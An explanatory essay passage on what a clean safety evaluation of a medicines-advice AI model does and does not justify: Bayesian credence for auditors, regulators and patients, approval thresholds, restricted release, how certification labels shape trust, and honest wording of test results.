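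The most important simplification is assuming that q is the same for both models, although a developer with a dangerous model has more reason to rig the test. If the patient's q of 20% is the average of 38% for the worse model and 2% for the better one, her likelihood ratio falls to 2.4 and her credence to 70%. If q is instead 20% for the worse model and zero for the better one, her credence stays at 80%.

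Even odds may also be too generous, because a lax test encourages developers to submit bad models. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) analyses this problem for drug trials. If a trial costs the company C and approval brings in revenue R, the paper recommends setting the chance of wrongly approving a drug at about C/(4R). With a $1 million test and $100 million in revenue, that chance would be 0.25%. In the example, the regulator thinks the worse model has a 9.7% chance of passing. A developer that knew its model was bad could expect $9.7 million in revenue from a $1 million test, and would probably apply.

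If the starting odds are 9 to 1 against the system being the better model, the same 30,000 clean questions raise the probability that it is the better model to 65% for the auditor, 53% for the regulator and 31% for the patient.

Real models can also have failure rates other than the two in the example. Suppose the auditor divides her credence equally between 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. After the clean run, her credences are 3%, 42% and 55%. She has nearly ruled out the worst rate but has learned little about which of the other two is right. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent and that the pharmacists miss nothing.

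### When approval beats refusal

A regulator can act on a probability without settling whether anyone has knowledge, but she needs to know how high the probability must be. Let c be her credence that the model is good, B the net benefit of approving a good model and L the net loss from approving a bad one. If refusal counts as zero, approval has an expected value of

c × B − (1 − c) × L

This is positive when c is greater than L / (L + B).

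Doctors use similar reasoning when they are unsure of a diagnosis. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without further tests above the upper one. Testing is worthwhile only between the two, where the result could change the doctor's decision.

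In the earlier regulator's example, a good model brings $1 million in benefits and a bad one causes $100 million in harm, so approval is worthwhile only if the probability that the model is good exceeds 100/101, or 99.0%. None of the three parties reaches that threshold. Even after 300,000 clean questions, the auditor is at 98.7%. At the regulator's 91%, approval would have an expected loss of about $8.2 million.

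The harm from a wrong decision depends on what patients would do without the model. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024), a review of methods for planning drug trials, notes that for a disease that is always fatal, missing a good drug may be worse than approving a useless one. For high blood pressure, which doctors can already treat with many drugs, missing another good drug does less harm. Likewise, refusing the model does little harm if patients can phone a pharmacist, and more if they have nobody to ask.

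Developers sometimes publish a limit without this step. Stelling and colleagues quote one company that will deploy its model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. That criterion is easy to test, since it would be supported with 95% confidence if the model answered none of 59 randomly chosen restricted queries. Whether 1 in 20 is tolerable depends on what someone could do with the answers.

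### Why one result can justify a limited release

A regulator can often choose something between approval and refusal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual, gated and hosted release as options for different levels of risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) represents such options by multiplying the expected harm by a factor. The factor is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's service and lower when access is restricted. It can exceed 1 when the developer publishes the weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. The paper describes its values for these factors as illustrative.

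Their factor applies only to the harm, but a restriction usually reduces the benefits too. The table uses invented figures and the regulator's credence of 91%.

| Release | Benefit if good | Loss if bad | Threshold | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $1 million | $100 million | 99.0% | Loss of $8.2 million |
| A random 1% of users | $10,000 | $1 million | 99.0% | Loss of $82,000 |
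| Hospitals where a pharmacist checks each answer | $200,000 | $1 million | 83.3% | Gain of $91,000 |

Releasing the model to fewer people reduces the harm from a mistake but does not change the threshold, because the benefits shrink in the same proportion. The hospital release lowers the threshold because the pharmacists prevent most of the harm while patients keep a fifth of the benefit. At 91%, the regulator can approve the hospital release and refuse the general one based on the same test, but at the patient's 80%, neither release would be justified.

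The regulator should set these rules before she sees the result, or the developer may persuade her that whatever the system achieved was good enough. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), which proposes a scheme for companies such as banks, sets two thresholds for each measure in advance. A system that meets only the looser one may go into restricted use, with extra review and a commitment to meet the stricter one by a set date. A good result on one measure cannot make up for a bad result on another.

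Suppose the looser limit for the medicines model is one dangerous answer in 5,000 and the stricter limit is one in 100,000. The 30,000 clean questions support a rate below 1 in 10,000, so the model qualifies for restricted use. If the looser limit were 1 in 20,000, the test results would be consistent with rates above and below each limit. *EnterpriseVal* treats that as a reason to collect more samples before deciding.

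### What each party should do next

The auditor should certify only the claim she tested. She can report a bound on the rate of dangerous answers for this version of the model and this pool of questions, but she should decline to certify that the model is safe or never gives a dangerous answer. Kaur compares this to medicine, where the size of a clinical trial limits how strong a claim it can support. Kaur reviewed eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If the failure rate in question is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot double the odds that the model fails at half that rate rather than at the full rate. In such cases, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building a larger benchmark.

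The regulator should usually lower q before she asks for more trials. While q is 5%, no number of clean questions can raise her credence above 95%. If she reduced q to 1%, her credence would be 94.2% with the existing 30,000 questions and 98.7% with 60,000, and it would stay at about that level even with 300,000. She could reduce q by having the auditor use a public random draw, requiring proof of which model answered, or paying a second team to rescore some of the answers. At two minutes an answer, rescoring a random fifth of the existing 30,000 would take 200 hours, whereas scoring another 270,000 would take 9,000 hours.

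If she needed only 94%, however, extra questions might be the cheaper choice. Doubling the test to 60,000 questions while q stays at 5% would give her 94.7%, slightly more than the reduction in q achieves alone. But the general release requires 99.0%, which she can't reach even with q at 1%. If she could reduce q to 0.5%, 100,000 clean questions would give her 99.4%.

The patient can do little about the test, so she should judge the institutions behind it. If she learned enough about the auditor to lower her q from 20% to 5%, her credence would rise from 80% to 91%. Goldman's questions about experts can help her, and she can also find out whether the auditor has ever published a failure. Brundage and colleagues cite polling that suggests Americans prefer evaluation by independent experts to either company self-assessment or direct government testing.

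Unlike the regulator, a member of the public can also choose what to use the model for. If a bad answer would harm her about as much as a good one would help, her threshold is 50%, and 80% is plenty. That might be true when she asks which questions to raise with her doctor. If she wants to know how much of a medicine to give a child, a bad answer might do 100 times as much harm as a good one would do good, so 80% is too low and she should ask a pharmacist.

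### How people read AI labels

Most patients will never see a likelihood ratio and may see only a label or certificate. Kaur points out that rescoring or reformatting a test result cannot add evidence to it. Putting the result on a label cannot add evidence either, but a label can still help people who would not read the report, if their trust matches what it certifies.

Two studies found that labels raise trust in AI, but they differ on whether the effect depends on the stakes. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people chosen to match the census. A label increased trust and willingness to use AI, more so for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis than for low-stakes ones such as music. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, the largest with 846 people in the UK. A label raised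 trust in a fictional system's competence from 4.27 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale, but the effect was about the same for choosing songs as for screening job applicants.

They also found that people who saw a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less, by 0.3 points. They attribute this to having seen the label. But the order was random, so about half of those people rated the unlabelled system before seeing the label, and the explanation can't be right for them.

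*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered study, found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood those seals least. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) tested different features of certificates on 203 German participants. Who issued the certificate mattered most, and self-certification made almost no difference. For high-risk uses, participants also trusted a certificate for the application itself more than one for how the company developed it. These reactions are sensible, since a developer's own certificate does little to reduce q.

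The most worrying result comes from Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*. She showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with randomly assigned red, yellow or green trustworthiness labels. She described the seven criteria behind the label but deliberately left out what a product had to do to earn each colour. Trust still rose steeply from red to green. Relying on the colour was understandable because participants had little else to go on, but their trust was unrelated to any property of the products. They rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow one, so a developer whose product would earn a red label may do better without a label.

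All these studies used hypothetical systems or scenarios, and none of them varied how well a working system performed. An experiment with 644 participants apparently did vary performance, using an AI that identified bacterial infestations. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of that work, certification raised trust and lowered vigilance before people used the system. After they had used it, their trust depended mainly on how reliable it had been. If the summary is accurate, experience can correct the trust created by a misleading label when failures are frequent enough to notice, but a patient will not notice a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

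Labels also last longer than many models. The Swiss label that Scharowski and colleagues used is valid for three years, with two audits in that time. A developer might replace the medicines model several times before the label expires.

### How to word a public statement

The auditor could publish the result as follows:

> In March 2027, we drew 30,000 questions at random from 400,000 that patients had sent to a hospital advice service. Version 3.0 of the model answered them, with the same system prompt and filters that customers receive. Pharmacists read every answer and judged none of them dangerous. If the draw and the scoring were sound, we can be 95% confident that the model gives no more than one dangerous answer per 10,000 questions like these. A service that answers a million questions a day could still give up to 100 dangerous answers daily. We did not test other versions, other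 languages or attempts to mislead the model. The developer paid us but did not choose the questions, and we had agreed to publish the result whatever it was.

The developer might prefer this:

> Independent experts have proved that our model is 99.99% safe for patients.

The 99.99% figure has some basis, because a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 means that more than 99.99% of answers are not dangerous. But many readers will take it as the probability that the model is safe, and nobody in the example has grounds for that much confidence. The auditor has 94% credence in the lower failure rate, and even the better model sometimes gives dangerous answers.

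Readers can't tell from the word "proved" that even a sound test has a 5% risk of error, or that the test may have been unsound. "Safe for patients" covers questions that nobody tested, and "our model" will seem to include version 3.1 once the developer releases it. The word "independent" doesn't show who paid for the test.

The auditor leaves her own 94% credence out of her statement because it depends on her having drawn the questions herself, and a patient who adopted it would be overconfident. Her statement instead includes the condition "if the draw and the scoring were sound", so readers can apply their own doubts about both.

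The longer statement may put readers off. In interviews reported in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), some people worried that technical measures on a label would overwhelm or bore the people who use AI. A label for the medicines model could leave out the confidence level and keep the facts that are easy to understand: "No dangerous answers to 30,000 randomly chosen patient questions. Version 3.0, March 2027. Test paid for by the developer."
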